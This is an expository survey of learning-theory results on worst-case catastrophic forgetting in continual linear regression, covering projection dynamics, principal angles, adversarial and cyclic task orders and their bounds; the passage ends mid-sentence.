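# Worst-case forgetting bounds and generalisation guarantees in continual learning

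## Forgetting as a quantity and what a worst-case bound says

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, usually without access to data from the earlier ones. Fitting a new task changes parameters that the old tasks also depend on, so the model often gets worse at those tasks. Researchers call this decline forgetting. Since the early 2020s, learning theorists have tried to bound how much a model can forget when the tasks are as unfavourable as possible, and to determine whether forgetting vanishes as training continues. A partly separate set of results concerns performance on unseen data.

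Researchers observed forgetting long before they developed the theory. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the addition facts involving one, then those involving two, and found that it could no longer answer the first set. They called this effect catastrophic interference, though "catastrophic forgetting" is now the more common term. A review of the early literature, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits their paper and one by Roger Ratcliff with bringing the problem to the field's attention.

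A modern example is the pedestrian detector that motivates *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022). A self-driving car has to detect pedestrians in several distant countries, but its engineers can drive it in only one at a time. They train the detector until it works well there, ship the car to the next country and train again, perhaps returning to some places later. What counts as a pedestrian stays the same throughout, but a forest road gives very different images from a city street. The question is whether the final detector will still work everywhere it has been.

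### Forgetting, worst-case forgetting and "catastrophic"

Write $T$ for the number of distinct tasks (countries), $k$ for the number of learning steps, with one task fitted per step, and $d$ for the number of parameters. Task $m$ consists of a matrix $X_m$, with one row per training example, and a vector of labels $y_m$. The model is linear, so its predictions on task $m$ are $X_m w$, where $w$ is the parameter vector. If $\tau(t)$ denotes the task at step $t$ and $w_t$ the parameters after that step, the loss on that task is $\mathcal{L}_t(w) = \|X_{\tau(t)} w - y_{\tau(t)}\|^2$, and forgetting after $k$ steps is the average rise in loss since each task was current:

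$$F(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\big(\mathcal{L}_t(w_k) - \mathcal{L}_t(w_t)\big).$$

Most of the theory assumes that the learner fits every task perfectly, so $\mathcal{L}_t(w_t) = 0$ and forgetting is the final model's average loss on the training data it has already seen. The sum runs over steps, so a country that the car visits ten times counts ten times. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) puts a factor of ½ in the loss, which the 2022 paper does not, and this halves every number.

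Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, measure forgetting by the squared distance between the current parameters and each old task's optimum instead of by loss, as a surrogate that makes their analysis tractable. Staying close to an old task's optimum keeps the loss on that task low, but parameters can also move far from the optimum without raising the loss, in directions that the task's data do not constrain. A bound on loss-based forgetting therefore need not bound the distance, and results from different papers are comparable only after checking which quantity they bound.

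Worst-case forgetting is the largest value of $F(k)$ that any permitted set of tasks can produce under a given task order:

$$\sup_{S \in \mathcal{S}_T} F_{\tau,S}(k),$$

where $S$ is a collection of $T$ tasks and $\mathcal{S}_T$ contains every collection that meets the assumptions. Evron and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic if this supremum does not go to zero as $k$ grows. This is a technical sense of the word, and a model can forget a great deal in practice without meeting it.

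The supremum has to be inside the limit for the definition to be informative. When a fixed, finite set of tasks repeats in a cycle, the parameters eventually converge to a solution of all of them, so forgetting goes to zero for every collection, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Taking the supremum first requires one rate that holds for all collections, including those an adversary picks for a particular $k$ (the worst tasks for ten steps are generally not the worst for a thousand).

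### What the tasks must satisfy

Without restrictions, the supremum would be infinite, because multiplying all labels by a million multiplies the losses by a million squared. Evron and colleagues impose two conditions.

The first assumption, bounded data, caps the largest singular value of each $X_m$ at 1, so changing the parameters by a vector of length 1 changes the vector of predictions on any task by at most length 1. This only sets the scale. The second, joint realizability, is more restrictive because it requires one parameter vector, of length at most 1, to fit every task's data perfectly. The shortest such vector is the offline solution $w^\star$, which a learner with all the data could find directly. For the detector, joint realizability excludes a pair of countries that attach different labels to the same image. It also excludes cases where forgetting would be *desirable* because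 a new task contradicts an old one, which is one reason Evron and colleagues give for assuming it. The assumption generally fails when labels are noisy.

Under these conditions, forgetting (without the factor of ½) lies between 0 and 1. In papers that do not fix the scale, $R$ is the largest singular value across tasks, and the bounds have a factor of $R^2\|w^\star\|^2$.

The model must also be overparameterised, meaning that each task leaves some parameter directions undetermined, so infinitely many settings fit it perfectly. If a task determined all $d$ parameters, its only solution would be $w^\star$, and the learner would have nothing left to learn after that task. Gradient descent run to convergence from $w_{t-1}$ finds the nearest solution. This is the projection of $w_{t-1}$ onto the task's solution set, and much of the theory follows from it.

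Nobody deploys a linear pedestrian detector, so why study one? Partly because it is the simplest model that forgets, and the outcome of training has an exact formula. The link to neural networks runs through the neural tangent kernel regime. Let $f(x; w)$ be a network's output on input $x$. For a very wide network, with suitable scaling, training can fit the data while moving the weights only slightly from their initial values $w_0$, and over such a short distance the output is almost linear in the weights:

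$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla_w f(x; w_0)^\top (w - w_0).$$

The gradient at initialisation acts as a fixed feature vector, and training becomes linear regression on those features, though this is exact only in the limit of infinite width. Results for linear regression carry over, with $d$ now equal to the number of weights, which is why Evron and colleagues worked so hard to remove $d$ from the bounds. It is less clear how well these results apply to ordinary networks. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) supports the idea that greater width reduces forgetting, but in the kernel regime and with early stopping. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, count the dependence on linear structure or infinite width as a main limitation of existing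 theory. The linear results do not cover networks whose weights move far enough to learn new features.

### Who chooses the order

A worst-case statement always refers to a task order, and the literature works mainly with four.

- In an arbitrary order there is no restriction. The hardest version shows each task once, so $k = T$, and the adversary who picks the tasks also picks their sequence.
- In a cyclic order tasks 1 to $T$ come in the same sequence again and again, as when engineers train a detector through morning, noon, evening and night, day after day.
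- Random order with replacement draws one of the $T$ tasks uniformly at each step, independently of the past, so repeats happen by chance.
- Random order without replacement shuffles the tasks once and shows each at most once.

$F(k)$ is random under the two random orders, so theorists bound its expected value. The adversary still picks the tasks, but must do so before the order is drawn. Forgetting can be catastrophic under an arbitrary order, but not under the other three.

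### Forgetting, regret and test error

Online learning, the study of learners that predict and update one step at a time, has its own standard quantity, regret. In the present setting average regret is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|X_{\tau(t)} w_{t-1} - y_{\tau(t)}\|^2,$$

the loss of each model on the task that comes *next*, before training on it. Forgetting looks backwards from the final model. Both use training data only, whereas test error is the final model's expected loss on new examples from the tasks.

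A toy detector with three parameters shows how much these can differ. Country A supplies one training example, the input (1, 0, 0) with label 0. Country B supplies (0.8, 0.6, 0) with label 0.6, and country C supplies (0, 1, 0) with label 1. The third coordinate is nonzero only for night-time images, and all three training examples are daytime images. Half of the images in every country are night-time images, with input (0, 0, 1) and correct label 1. To keep the arithmetic short, the daytime images in each country are all identical to its training example. The learner starts at zero and moves to the nearest parameters that fit the current example, which for inputs of length 1 means $w_t = w_{t-1} + (y - x^\top w_{t-1})\,x$.

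If the car visits the countries in the order A, B, C, training on A changes nothing, because the initial parameters, all zero, already fit it. Training on B moves the parameters to (0.48, 0.36, 0), and training on C then moves them to (0.48, 1, 0). The final squared errors on the three training examples are 0.230, 0.147 and 0, an average of 0.126. The errors just before each training step were 0, 0.36 and 0.41, an average of 0.257. If the car takes the reverse route, training on C moves the parameters to (0, 1, 0), which also fits A and B, so the later steps change nothing.

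| Route | Forgetting | Average regret | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.126 | 0.257 | 0.563 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

Reversing the route eliminates forgetting but increases regret. Test error is at least 0.5 in either direction because no daytime example contains information about the third parameter.

Evron and colleagues give more extreme contrasts between forgetting and regret. If the tasks are orthogonal, meaning that their inputs share no direction, forgetting is zero while regret is large. If each task differs only slightly from the one before, regret can vanish over a long enough sequence while forgetting approaches 1, so the learner is well prepared for each new task but ends up losing nearly all the earlier ones.

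### Reading a bound of the form C/k

A worst-case bound might state that forgetting after $k$ steps is at most $C/k$. For example, Schliserman and Koren (2026) prove in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* that, under random order with replacement, expected forgetting is at most $10R^2\|w^\star\|^2/k$. Dereziński and Dong (2026) had obtained the $1/k$ rate a few months earlier, in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, with a proof that AI models found. If $R$ and $\|w^\star\|$ are both 1, expected forgetting after 1,000 steps is at most 0.01, whether the model has ten parameters or ten billion and however the tasks are related. Bounds like this, which do not depend on the dimension, the condition number or the similarity of the tasks, are called universal.

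The same bound is uninformative for sequences of 20 steps or fewer. Schliserman and Koren's loss includes a factor of ½, so forgetting can never exceed 0.5 on this scale, and $10/k$ drops below 0.5 only after 20 steps. The bound also applies to the expectation over random task orders, so forgetting can exceed it for a particular order. By Markov's inequality, the probability that forgetting exceeds ten times the bound is at most one in ten. Because the bound has to hold for the worst tasks, it may greatly overstate forgetting on ordinary ones.

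A more troublesome problem is that a small average can hide a large loss on one task. Multiplying the bound by $k$ shows that the losses over all $k$ past steps add up to at most $C$, but that whole total could fall on one step. If the car visits some country only once, the bound alone permits the error there to stay large for ever while the average falls as promised. Repetition helps because, in a cyclic order, each of the $T$ tasks accounts for $k/T$ of the terms after a whole number of cycles. The loss on any one task is then at most $CT/k$, which goes to zero but is $T$ times weaker than the bound on the average. The toy route A, B, C shows the effect on a small scale, with an error in country A nearly twice the average.

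Then there is unseen data. Zheng and colleagues make the missing part explicit for a model that sees $T$ tasks once each. Let $\mathcal{L}_i$ now be the average loss on task $i$'s training examples and $G_i$ the expected loss on new data from the same task. The rise in $G_i$ between learning task $i$ and the end of training splits exactly into

$$\big[G_i(w_T) - \mathcal{L}_i(w_T)\big] + \big[\mathcal{L}_i(w_T) - \mathcal{L}_i(w_i)\big] + \big[\mathcal{L}_i(w_i) - G_i(w_i)\big].$$

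The first bracket is the final model's generalisation gap on an old task. The middle bracket, averaged over the earlier tasks, is forgetting on the training data, the only part that a bound like $C/k$ controls. The last bracket is the generalisation gap right after learning the task, with its sign reversed, so a model that generalised badly from the start has less performance on unseen data to lose. On the toy route C, B, A, the three brackets are 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for each earlier country, so forgetting on unseen data is zero even though the detector misses every night-time pedestrian. Backward transfer, the usual experimental measure of forgetting, is computed from changes on held-out test sets, so it corresponds to the whole sum.

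Random orders do give one guarantee about new data. When the tasks are independent draws from a distribution, Schliserman and Koren bound the model's expected loss on a fresh draw. They then derive the forgetting bound from it with an extra stability argument, which is needed because the final parameters depend on the tasks already seen. If the distribution covers infinitely many countries, this guarantee covers countries the car has never visited. If it is a uniform choice among $T$ fixed datasets, the fresh draw is one of those same datasets, and the guarantee does not cover new images from any of them.

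## Repeated projection and task orders with near-total forgetting

Gradient descent run to convergence stops at the parameters nearest its starting point that fit the task. The gradient of $\|Xw-y\|^2$ is $2X^\top(Xw-y)$, a weighted sum of the rows of $X$, which are the task's training inputs. Every update therefore lies in the row space of $X$ (the set of all weighted sums of its rows), so training never moves the parameters in directions at right angles to all the inputs. Two parameter vectors that both fit the task can differ only in those directions. Any other solution is therefore the one gradient descent finds plus a step at right angles to the total change made by training, so by Pythagoras it is further from the starting point.

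Let $X^+$ be the pseudo-inverse of $X$, the matrix for which $X^+b$ is the shortest solution of a solvable system $Xw=b$. The parameters after step $t$ are then

$$w_t = w_{t-1} + X_{\tau(t)}^+\big(y_{\tau(t)} - X_{\tau(t)}w_{t-1}\big).$$

At this point Evron and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, use joint realizability. The offline solution $w^\star$ fits every task, so they replace $y_{\tau(t)}$ with $X_{\tau(t)}w^\star$ and subtract $w^\star$ from both sides. With $e_t = w_t - w^\star$ for the error after step $t$, this gives

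$$e_t = P_{\tau(t)}\,e_{t-1}, \qquad P_m = I - X_m^+X_m.$$

The matrix $P_m$ projects onto the null space of $X_m$, the directions that task $m$'s data leave undetermined. Learning task $m$ removes the part of the error that affects predictions on its training data and leaves the rest unchanged. Since $w_0 = 0$, the final error is $e_k = -P_{\tau(k)}\cdots P_{\tau(1)}w^\star$. The labels affect this error only through $w^\star$, so it depends only on $w^\star$ and the sequence of null spaces.

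In the toy detector with three countries, $w^\star$ is (0, 1, 0), so the error starts at (0, −1, 0). On the route A, B, C, training on A changes nothing. Training on B moves the error to (0.48, −0.64, 0), and training on C deletes the second coordinate, which leaves (0.48, 0, 0). The lengths are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.48. The error can never grow, because each step runs at right angles to the error that remains after it. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, write this as

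$$\|e_t\|^2 = \|e_{t-1}\|^2 - \|w_t - w_{t-1}\|^2.$$

No step moves the detector further from $w^\star$, yet its loss on country A rises from 0 to 0.23. The projection for country B shortened the error but also rotated it, giving it a component of size 0.48 in the first coordinate, the only one that affects the loss on country A.

In these terms, forgetting is

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|X_{\tau(t)}e_k\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|(I-P_{\tau(t)})\,e_k\|^2.$$

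The length of $(I-P_m)e_k$ is the distance from the final parameters to the nearest ones that fit task $m$, so the right-hand side is the average squared distance from the final parameters to the solution spaces of the tasks trained on so far. The two sides are equal when every nonzero singular value of the data matrices is 1, as in the toy detector, so an adversary can choose such data without lowering the worst-case forgetting. Schliserman and Koren use the same distance to define forgetting for any tasks whose solution sets are closed and convex, including tasks other than regression.

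### The Kaczmarz method

This procedure is much older than continual learning. In 1937 Stefan Kaczmarz proposed solving a system of linear equations by projecting onto the solutions of one equation at a time, and in 1980 Tommy Elfving gave a version that handles a block of equations at once. Needell and Tropp (2012), in *Paved with Good Intentions*, write the block update for a system $Ax=b$ as

$$x_j = x_{j-1} + A_\tau^+\,(b_\tau - A_\tau x_{j-1}),$$

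where $\tau$ is the set of equations chosen at step $j$. If the tasks' data matrices are stacked into one tall matrix, with each task as a block, this is the continual-learning update in different letters. Evron and colleagues state the equivalence formally in the 2025 paper: for jointly realizable tasks, in any order, the two methods produce the same parameters at every step. (The continual learner never computes a pseudo-inverse, since gradient descent reaches the same point without one.) They go on to relate the block update to stochastic gradient descent, which matters for random orders.

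One might expect decades of work on the Kaczmarz method to have settled how much a linear model forgets. It mostly answers another question, how fast the error $e_k$ itself shrinks, and the answer depends on the particular equations. When the stacked matrix $A$ has full column rank, the equations are consistent and each step draws one of $T$ blocks uniformly at random, Needell and Tropp's bound becomes

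$$\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2 \le \Big(1-\frac{\sigma_{\min}^2(A)}{\beta T}\Big)^{j}\,\|e_0\|^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest singular value of $A$ and $\beta$ is an upper bound on the squared singular values of the blocks.

Suppose a model with two parameters learns two tasks, each with one training example of length 1, and the tasks' solution lines cross at an angle of 1°. Then $\sigma_{\min}^2$ is about 0.00015, and the right-hand side takes about 9,100 steps to halve, yet forgetting never exceeds about 0.0003. This is because, once the learner has fitted either task, the error lies along that task's line and has length at most 1, so the parameters are at most sin 1° ≈ 0.017 from the other line. A smaller angle slows convergence to $w^\star$ but lowers this limit on forgetting. Bounds on the distance to $w^\star$ also bound forgetting, but they become trivial in the worst case,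 which is why Evron and colleagues analyse the residuals directly.

### Angles between two tasks

How much a projection shortens the error depends on the angles between tasks. Two lines in a plane form a single angle, but the row spaces of two tasks can have many dimensions, and describing their relation takes a list of *principal angles*. To find them, choose a unit vector $u_1$ from one row space and $v_1$ from the other so that the angle between them is as small as possible. That angle is $\theta_1$. Then look for the closest pair again, using only vectors at right angles to the ones already chosen, and continue until the smaller row space has no directions left. Each angle is

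$$\theta_i = \arccos|u_i^\top v_i|,$$

which lies between 0° and 90°. Two different planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, for example, so their first principal angle is 0°, and the second is the tilt between them. The nonzero principal angles between two tasks' solution spaces are the same as those between their row spaces, so either pair will do.

Suppose now that the learner fits task 1 and then task 2, once each. After task 1, let the error have length 1 and point along a principal direction that makes an angle $\theta$ with task 2's solution space. Fitting task 2 shortens the error to $\cos\theta$. The new error lies in task 2's solution space, at the same angle $\theta$ to task 1's, so its distance from the solutions of task 1 is

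$$\cos\theta\,\sin\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\theta.$$

The loss on task 1 is at most the square of this. The loss on task 2 is zero, so averaging over the two steps halves this bound. Forgetting after learning two tasks once each is therefore at most 1/8, which occurs at an angle of 45°.

This calculation is the core of Evron and colleagues' no-forgetting theorem, which gives three equivalent conditions for two tasks:

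- the model forgets nothing, whatever the labels;
- $X_1P_2P_1 = 0$;
- every principal angle between the tasks is 0° or 90°.

The words "whatever the labels" are needed. On the toy route C, B, A, countries C and B form an angle of about 53°, but the detector forgets nothing because training on C happens to remove the whole error at once with those labels. Other labels on the same inputs would cause forgetting.

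The condition holds when one task's row space contains the other's, so that one country's images cover every direction found in the other's. It also holds when the row spaces are orthogonal, and when the second task determines everything that the first left open. Similarity alone therefore does not cause forgetting, at least on a single pass. Evron and colleagues give a small counterexample to a 2021 suggestion by Thang Doan and colleagues, based on an upper bound, that greater similarity brings a higher risk of forgetting. Task 1 has the single input (1, 0, 0, 0) with label $1/\sqrt2$, and task 2 repeats that example and adds (0, 1, 0, 0) with the same label. Forgetting is zero because task 2 includes task 1's example, but the earlier bound gives 1/4. That bound uses only the smallest principal angle, which is 0° here, so it does not distinguish complete overlap from the partial overlap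 that can cause forgetting. When two tasks alternate many times, however, small nonzero angles become the worst ones.

### Almost total forgetting in a single pass

A long sequence of tasks can do far more damage than two. For an arbitrary order that shows each of $k$ tasks once, Evron and colleagues prove that

$$1 - \sup_{S\in\mathcal{S}_k}F(k) \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{k}}$$

for some constant $C$. The worst case therefore comes arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1 as the sequence gets longer.

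The adversary has to keep the error long, because forgetting is at most $\|e_k\|^2$. A projection through an angle $\theta$ multiplies the error's length by $\cos\theta$, which is about $1-\theta^2/2$ for small angles. Halving a small angle cuts the lost length to about a quarter, so the error loses little length over a large turn made in many small steps. A single 90° turn reduces the error to zero, but $m$ equal turns leave a fraction $\cos^m(90°/m)$ of its length, which approaches 1 as $m$ grows. The construction therefore makes consecutive tasks similar. Even a long error causes no forgetting if it lies along the old tasks' solution spaces, so the adversary also places most of the tasks close to the first one and ends with a task nearly at right angles to them.

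Evron and colleagues mention a parallel in quantum physics, where closely spaced measurements act as projections on a system's state. According to *Quantum Zeno dynamics and quantum Zeno subspaces* (2007), John von Neumann proved that a suitable series of measurements can turn any quantum state into any other.

A two-dimensional example shows the same effects as the paper's construction with less algebra. Each task has one training example of length 1, so its solutions form a line through $w^\star$. The starting point is at distance 1 from $w^\star$.

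1. The first $k-m$ tasks all have the same solution line, which runs through both the starting point and $w^\star$. The initial parameters already fit these tasks, so training on them changes nothing. (Tilting the lines by minute amounts would make the tasks distinct and hardly affect the result.)
2. The solution lines of the remaining $m$ tasks turn by $90°/m$ each, so the last one is perpendicular to the shared line. Each projection multiplies the error by $\cos(90°/m)$, and its squared length at the end is $\cos^{2m}(90°/m)$.
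3. The final error is perpendicular to the shared line, so all of it counts as loss on each of the first $k-m$ tasks.

Those tasks make up a fraction $1-m/k$ of the sequence. The later tasks can only add to the total, so

$$F(k) \ge \Big(1-\frac{m}{k}\Big)\cos^{2m}\!\Big(\frac{90°}{m}\Big).$$

Summing the losses on the turning tasks as well gives the exact value, $\cos^{2m}(90°/m)\,\big(1-\tfrac{m+1}{2k}\big)$. For a sequence of 100 tasks, the result depends heavily on how many of them do the turning:

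| Turning tasks, $m$ | Turn per task | Squared error left | Lower bound | Exact forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 22.5° | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 5.6° | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.9° | 0.98 | 0 | 0.48 |

Too few turning tasks shrink the error too much, while too many leave few old tasks far from the last one. Forgetting falls short of 1 by at most $m/k$ for the $m$ turning tasks plus $\pi^2/(4m)$ for the error's lost length. This sum is smallest near $m = \tfrac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{k}$, where it equals $\pi/\sqrt{k}$, which gives the square root in the rate. For $k = 10{,}000$ and $m = 157$, forgetting is at least 0.97.

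The paper's proof makes the same trade-off with looser constants. It uses $72/\varepsilon^2+1$ tasks to get forgetting above $1-\varepsilon$, which means 7,201 tasks for forgetting above 0.9. The solution lines of 7,081 of these tasks are spread evenly over the first 7.4°, and those of the other 120 cover the rest of the right angle.

In the 100-task example with $m = 16$, the untrained model has an average loss of 0.085 over all the tasks. After training on all of them, the average loss is 0.78, about nine times as high, even though the parameters have moved closer to $w^\star$. Average regret is only 0.0014, because the squared steps add up to $1-\|e_k\|^2$, or about 0.14 over the 100 tasks. More generally, the losses on arriving tasks add up to at most $1-F(k)$ under the paper's assumptions, so forgetting can be nearly total only if the loss on almost every new task is already close to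 zero before the model trains on it.

### What the adversary needs

The forgetting is mostly due to the order of the tasks. If the learner takes the same 100 tasks in reverse, the first step projects the initial error onto a subspace perpendicular to it. This removes the error, so the model never forgets anything.

One possible remedy is to put dissimilar tasks next to each other. Tsipory and colleagues studied a greedy version, in which the learner always moves to the unseen task whose solution space is furthest from its current parameters. They prove that when each task leaves only one direction undetermined, as in the two-dimensional example, the final loss is at most $1/(eT)$ on their normalised scale, which is below 0.004 for 100 tasks. For tasks in general, forgetting can still be catastrophic. In any dimension $d \ge 30$ there are $d-1$ tasks on which the greedy order ends with an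 average loss of at least $1/8-1/(4d)$. Those tasks were constructed to make the greedy order fail, and on 50 regression tasks with random data it reduced the loss faster than a random order. If the learner may return to tasks it has already seen, the greedy rule avoids catastrophic forgetting even in the worst case, with a loss of order $1/\sqrt[3]{k}$.

Repetition also eliminates the forgetting in the two-dimensional example. After the last task, the error is perpendicular to the shared line, so revisiting any early task once reduces it to zero. In general a revisit helps less, but the near-total forgetting theorem requires an unlimited number of new tasks. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) likewise notes that in linear models, catastrophic forgetting appears only as the number of tasks goes to infinity.

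The learner also runs plain gradient descent on the current task, with no stored data and no penalty for moving away from old solutions. A single stored example from the shared line would be enough to prevent forgetting here. Training on it together with the first turning task would determine both parameters, and the learner would reach $w^\star$. Harder collections need more memory, but the theorem does not apply to methods that keep old data.

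The bad order, a long run of similar data followed by slow drift, does not seem far-fetched. A car driven gradually from forest into city would produce something like it. But the theorem also requires that one set of parameters fit all the data and that the starting point lie in just the wrong direction. It shows that no useful guarantee can cover every order for this learner, but gives little information about how often a bad one occurs.

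Theorists have therefore turned to cyclic and random orders. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) treats random orders as a natural model of non-adversarial sequences, and notes that researchers already use them implicitly when they build benchmarks by randomly splitting or permuting a dataset. Evron and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the tasks are shuffled once, worst-case expected forgetting vanishes as the number of tasks grows, even if no task is repeated.

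## Tasks repeated in a fixed cycle

When tasks repeat in a fixed cycle, forgetting is never catastrophic and eventually vanishes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. The worst-case rate has an exact formula for two tasks. For three or more, the best known upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $T$.

### Two alternating tasks

The single-pass calculation for two tasks extends to any even number of steps. Suppose their solution lines cross at an angle $\theta$. In the worst case the initial error has length 1 and lies along task 1's line, so the first step changes nothing, and each of the other $k-1$ steps multiplies the error's length by $\cos\theta$. Only task 1 has any loss at the end, and averaging over the two tasks gives

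$$F(k) = \tfrac12\,(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\sin^2\theta.$$

If the tasks have several principal angles, the error splits into one component per angle, and each evolves separately. Evron and colleagues (2022) prove that forgetting is then at most the largest value of this expression over the nonzero angles, and that some labels reach this bound.

The expression is largest when $\sin^2\theta = 1/k$, so the worst angle shrinks as training goes on. Substituting it gives the worst-case forgetting,

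$$\frac{1}{2k}\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)^{k-1} \approx \frac{1}{2e(k-1)}.$$

| Angle between the tasks | $k=2$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0005 | below $10^{-30}$ |
| 10° | 0.0146 | 0.0114 | 0.0007 |
| 1° | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Worst angle for that $k$ | 0.125 (at 45°) | 0.0194 (at 18.4°) | 0.0018 (at 5.7°) |

Tasks at 10° start with less than an eighth of the forgetting of tasks at 45°, but they overtake them in the third cycle and have about 23 times as much after ten steps. A wider angle causes more forgetting at first, but each projection also removes more of the error.

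This helps explain why Doan and colleagues and Evron and colleagues disagree about task similarity. Without regularisation, the two papers have the same formula for forgetting up to a constant factor, but Doan and colleagues draw their conclusion from a looser upper bound. For two tasks with a single angle $\theta$ between them, that bound is $\tfrac12\cos^2\theta$, whereas the true worst case is $\tfrac12\cos^2\theta\sin^2\theta$. At 10°, the bound is 0.485 and the true value is 0.0146. The bound omits the factor $\sin^2\theta$, which arises because fitting task 1 removes any error along task 1's inputs, and training on a very similar task 2 can put little of it back.

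The claim that similar tasks are riskier is partly right after many cycles, because the angle that causes the most forgetting approaches zero. But at any fixed $k$, tasks that are similar enough cause almost no forgetting, as the row for 1° shows. For a single pass, intermediate angles cause the most forgetting. Here the formula fits an empirical study of neural networks by Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, who found little forgetting when tasks were either very similar or very different.

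The factor $\sin^2\theta$ also explains why forgetting has a universal bound but the distance to $w^\star$ does not. The factor keeps forgetting low when the error hardly shrinks. The squared distance lacks this factor and can be as large as $(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}$, where $\theta$ is now the smallest nonzero angle.

Distance bounds for more than two tasks have the same weakness. *On the optimal error bound for the first step in the method of cyclic alternating projections* (2019) lists several, including one by Badea and Seifert under which a full cycle multiplies the error's length by at most

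$$\sqrt{1-\frac{3(T-1)}{T^3}(1-c)}.$$

The Friedrichs number $c$ generalises the cosine of the smallest nonzero angle between two subspaces to $T$ subspaces. As $c$ approaches 1, the factor also approaches 1, and in the limit the bound does not guarantee any progress.

### Three or more tasks

Let $r$ be the largest rank of any task's data matrix. After $k = nT$ steps, with at least $T$ full cycles, Evron and colleagues prove that

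$$\frac{T^2}{24ek} \;\le\; \sup_S F(k) \;\le\; \min\Big\{\frac{T^2}{\sqrt k},\; \frac{T^2(d-r)}{2k}\Big\}.$$

The upper bounds come from tracking how much of the error each cycle removes. Write $M = P_T\cdots P_1$ for one whole cycle and $v$ for the error after $n$ cycles, and let $\Delta_n = \|v\|^2 - \|Mv\|^2$ be the squared length that the *next* cycle will remove. In that next cycle, the learner fits task $m$ after $m$ steps. Its starting point therefore cannot be further from task $m$'s solutions than the combined length of those steps. By Pythagoras the squared step lengths add up to at most $\Delta_n$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the combined length is at most $\sqrt{m\Delta_n}$. The loss on task $m$ is thus at most $m\Delta_n$. The last task in the cycle has zero loss, and averaging over all $T$ gives

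$$F(nT) \le \frac{T-1}{2}\,\Delta_n.$$

A model that has forgotten a lot must therefore make a lot of progress in the next cycle. The squared error starts at 1 or less, so the progress over all cycles adds up to at most 1. If each cycle removed no more error than the one before, $\Delta_n$ would be at most $1/n$ and forgetting at most $T^2/2k$. But progress can increase, as in the two-task example with a small angle, where the second cycle removes almost twice as much error as the first because the first cycle's opening step does nothing.

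Evron and colleagues get around this in two ways. For the bound that depends on $d$, they add up the progress over a full set of perpendicular starting directions. This total cannot grow from one cycle to the next, and its sum over all cycles is at most $d-r$, so $\Delta_n \le (d-r)/n$. For the bound independent of $d$, they track how far each cycle moves the parameters. This distance cannot grow either, because applying $M$ never lengthens a vector. It is at most $\sqrt{T/n}$, and $\Delta_n$ is at most twice this distance, which gives the slower $1/\sqrt k$ rate.

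The lower bound uses a fan of $T$ solution lines in a plane, each at a small angle $t$ to its neighbour. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, reuse this construction and write out the order. The learner sweeps across the odd-numbered lines and comes back over the even-numbered ones, so consecutive tasks are at most $2t$ apart. With $t$ in radians, each step removes only a fraction of about $4t^2$ of the squared error. The whole fan is about $Tt$ wide, however, so the average squared distance from the final error, at one edge, to the other lines is about $T^2t^2/3$ per unit of squared error. Forgetting after $k$ steps is therefore roughly

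$$\frac{T^2t^2}{3}\,e^{-4kt^2}.$$

The adversary's best choice is $t = 1/(2\sqrt k)$, which gives $T^2/(12ek)$, twice the stated lower bound. With many tasks, the adversary can combine small steps with a wide spread, which is impossible with only two tasks.

In a plane, $d-r$ is 1, so the upper bound is $T^2/2k$ and matches the lower bound up to a constant. Evron and colleagues also prove the $T^2/k$ rate in every dimension for cycles that go through the tasks in order and then in reverse. Forgetting could exceed this rate only in many dimensions and with a cycle that lacks this symmetry.

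### Removing the dimension

The factor $d-r$ makes the faster bound useless for very large models. Jeong, Kong and colleagues (2023) removed this factor and kept the $1/k$ rate in *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Cyclic Forgetting*. They proved that worst-case forgetting after $n$ cycles is at most of order $T^2/n$, or $T^3/k$.

They first explain that the earlier argument could not give a better bound because it uses only the fact that a cycle never lengthens the error. Some linear maps with this property shorten the error only after many cycles. For example, a map can pass the error from coordinate 1 to coordinate 2 and so on up to $d$ without loss, then shorten it on the way back to coordinate 1. An error that starts in coordinate 1 then shrinks only once every $d$ cycles. A better bound has to use the fact that $M$ is a product of only $T$ projections.

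Jeong and colleagues use the numerical range of a matrix $A$, the set of complex numbers $v^*Av$ for all complex vectors $v$ of length 1. For a symmetric matrix, it is the interval from the smallest eigenvalue to the largest. Michel Crouzeix and César Palencia proved in 2017 that for every polynomial $p$, the norm of $p(A)$ is at most $1+\sqrt2$ times the largest value of $|p|$ on the numerical range of $A$. Jeong and colleagues apply this to $p(z) = z^n(1-z)$, because $\|M^n(I-M)\|$ bounds $\Delta_n$ from above. They then only need to bound $|z^n(1-z)|$ on the numerical range of $M$.

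All such numbers lie in the unit disc. If $z$ is well inside the disc then $z^n$ is tiny, and if $z$ is near 1 then $1-z$ is small. Trouble comes from points close to the unit circle but away from 1, which the numerical range of a rotation can contain. For a product of projections,

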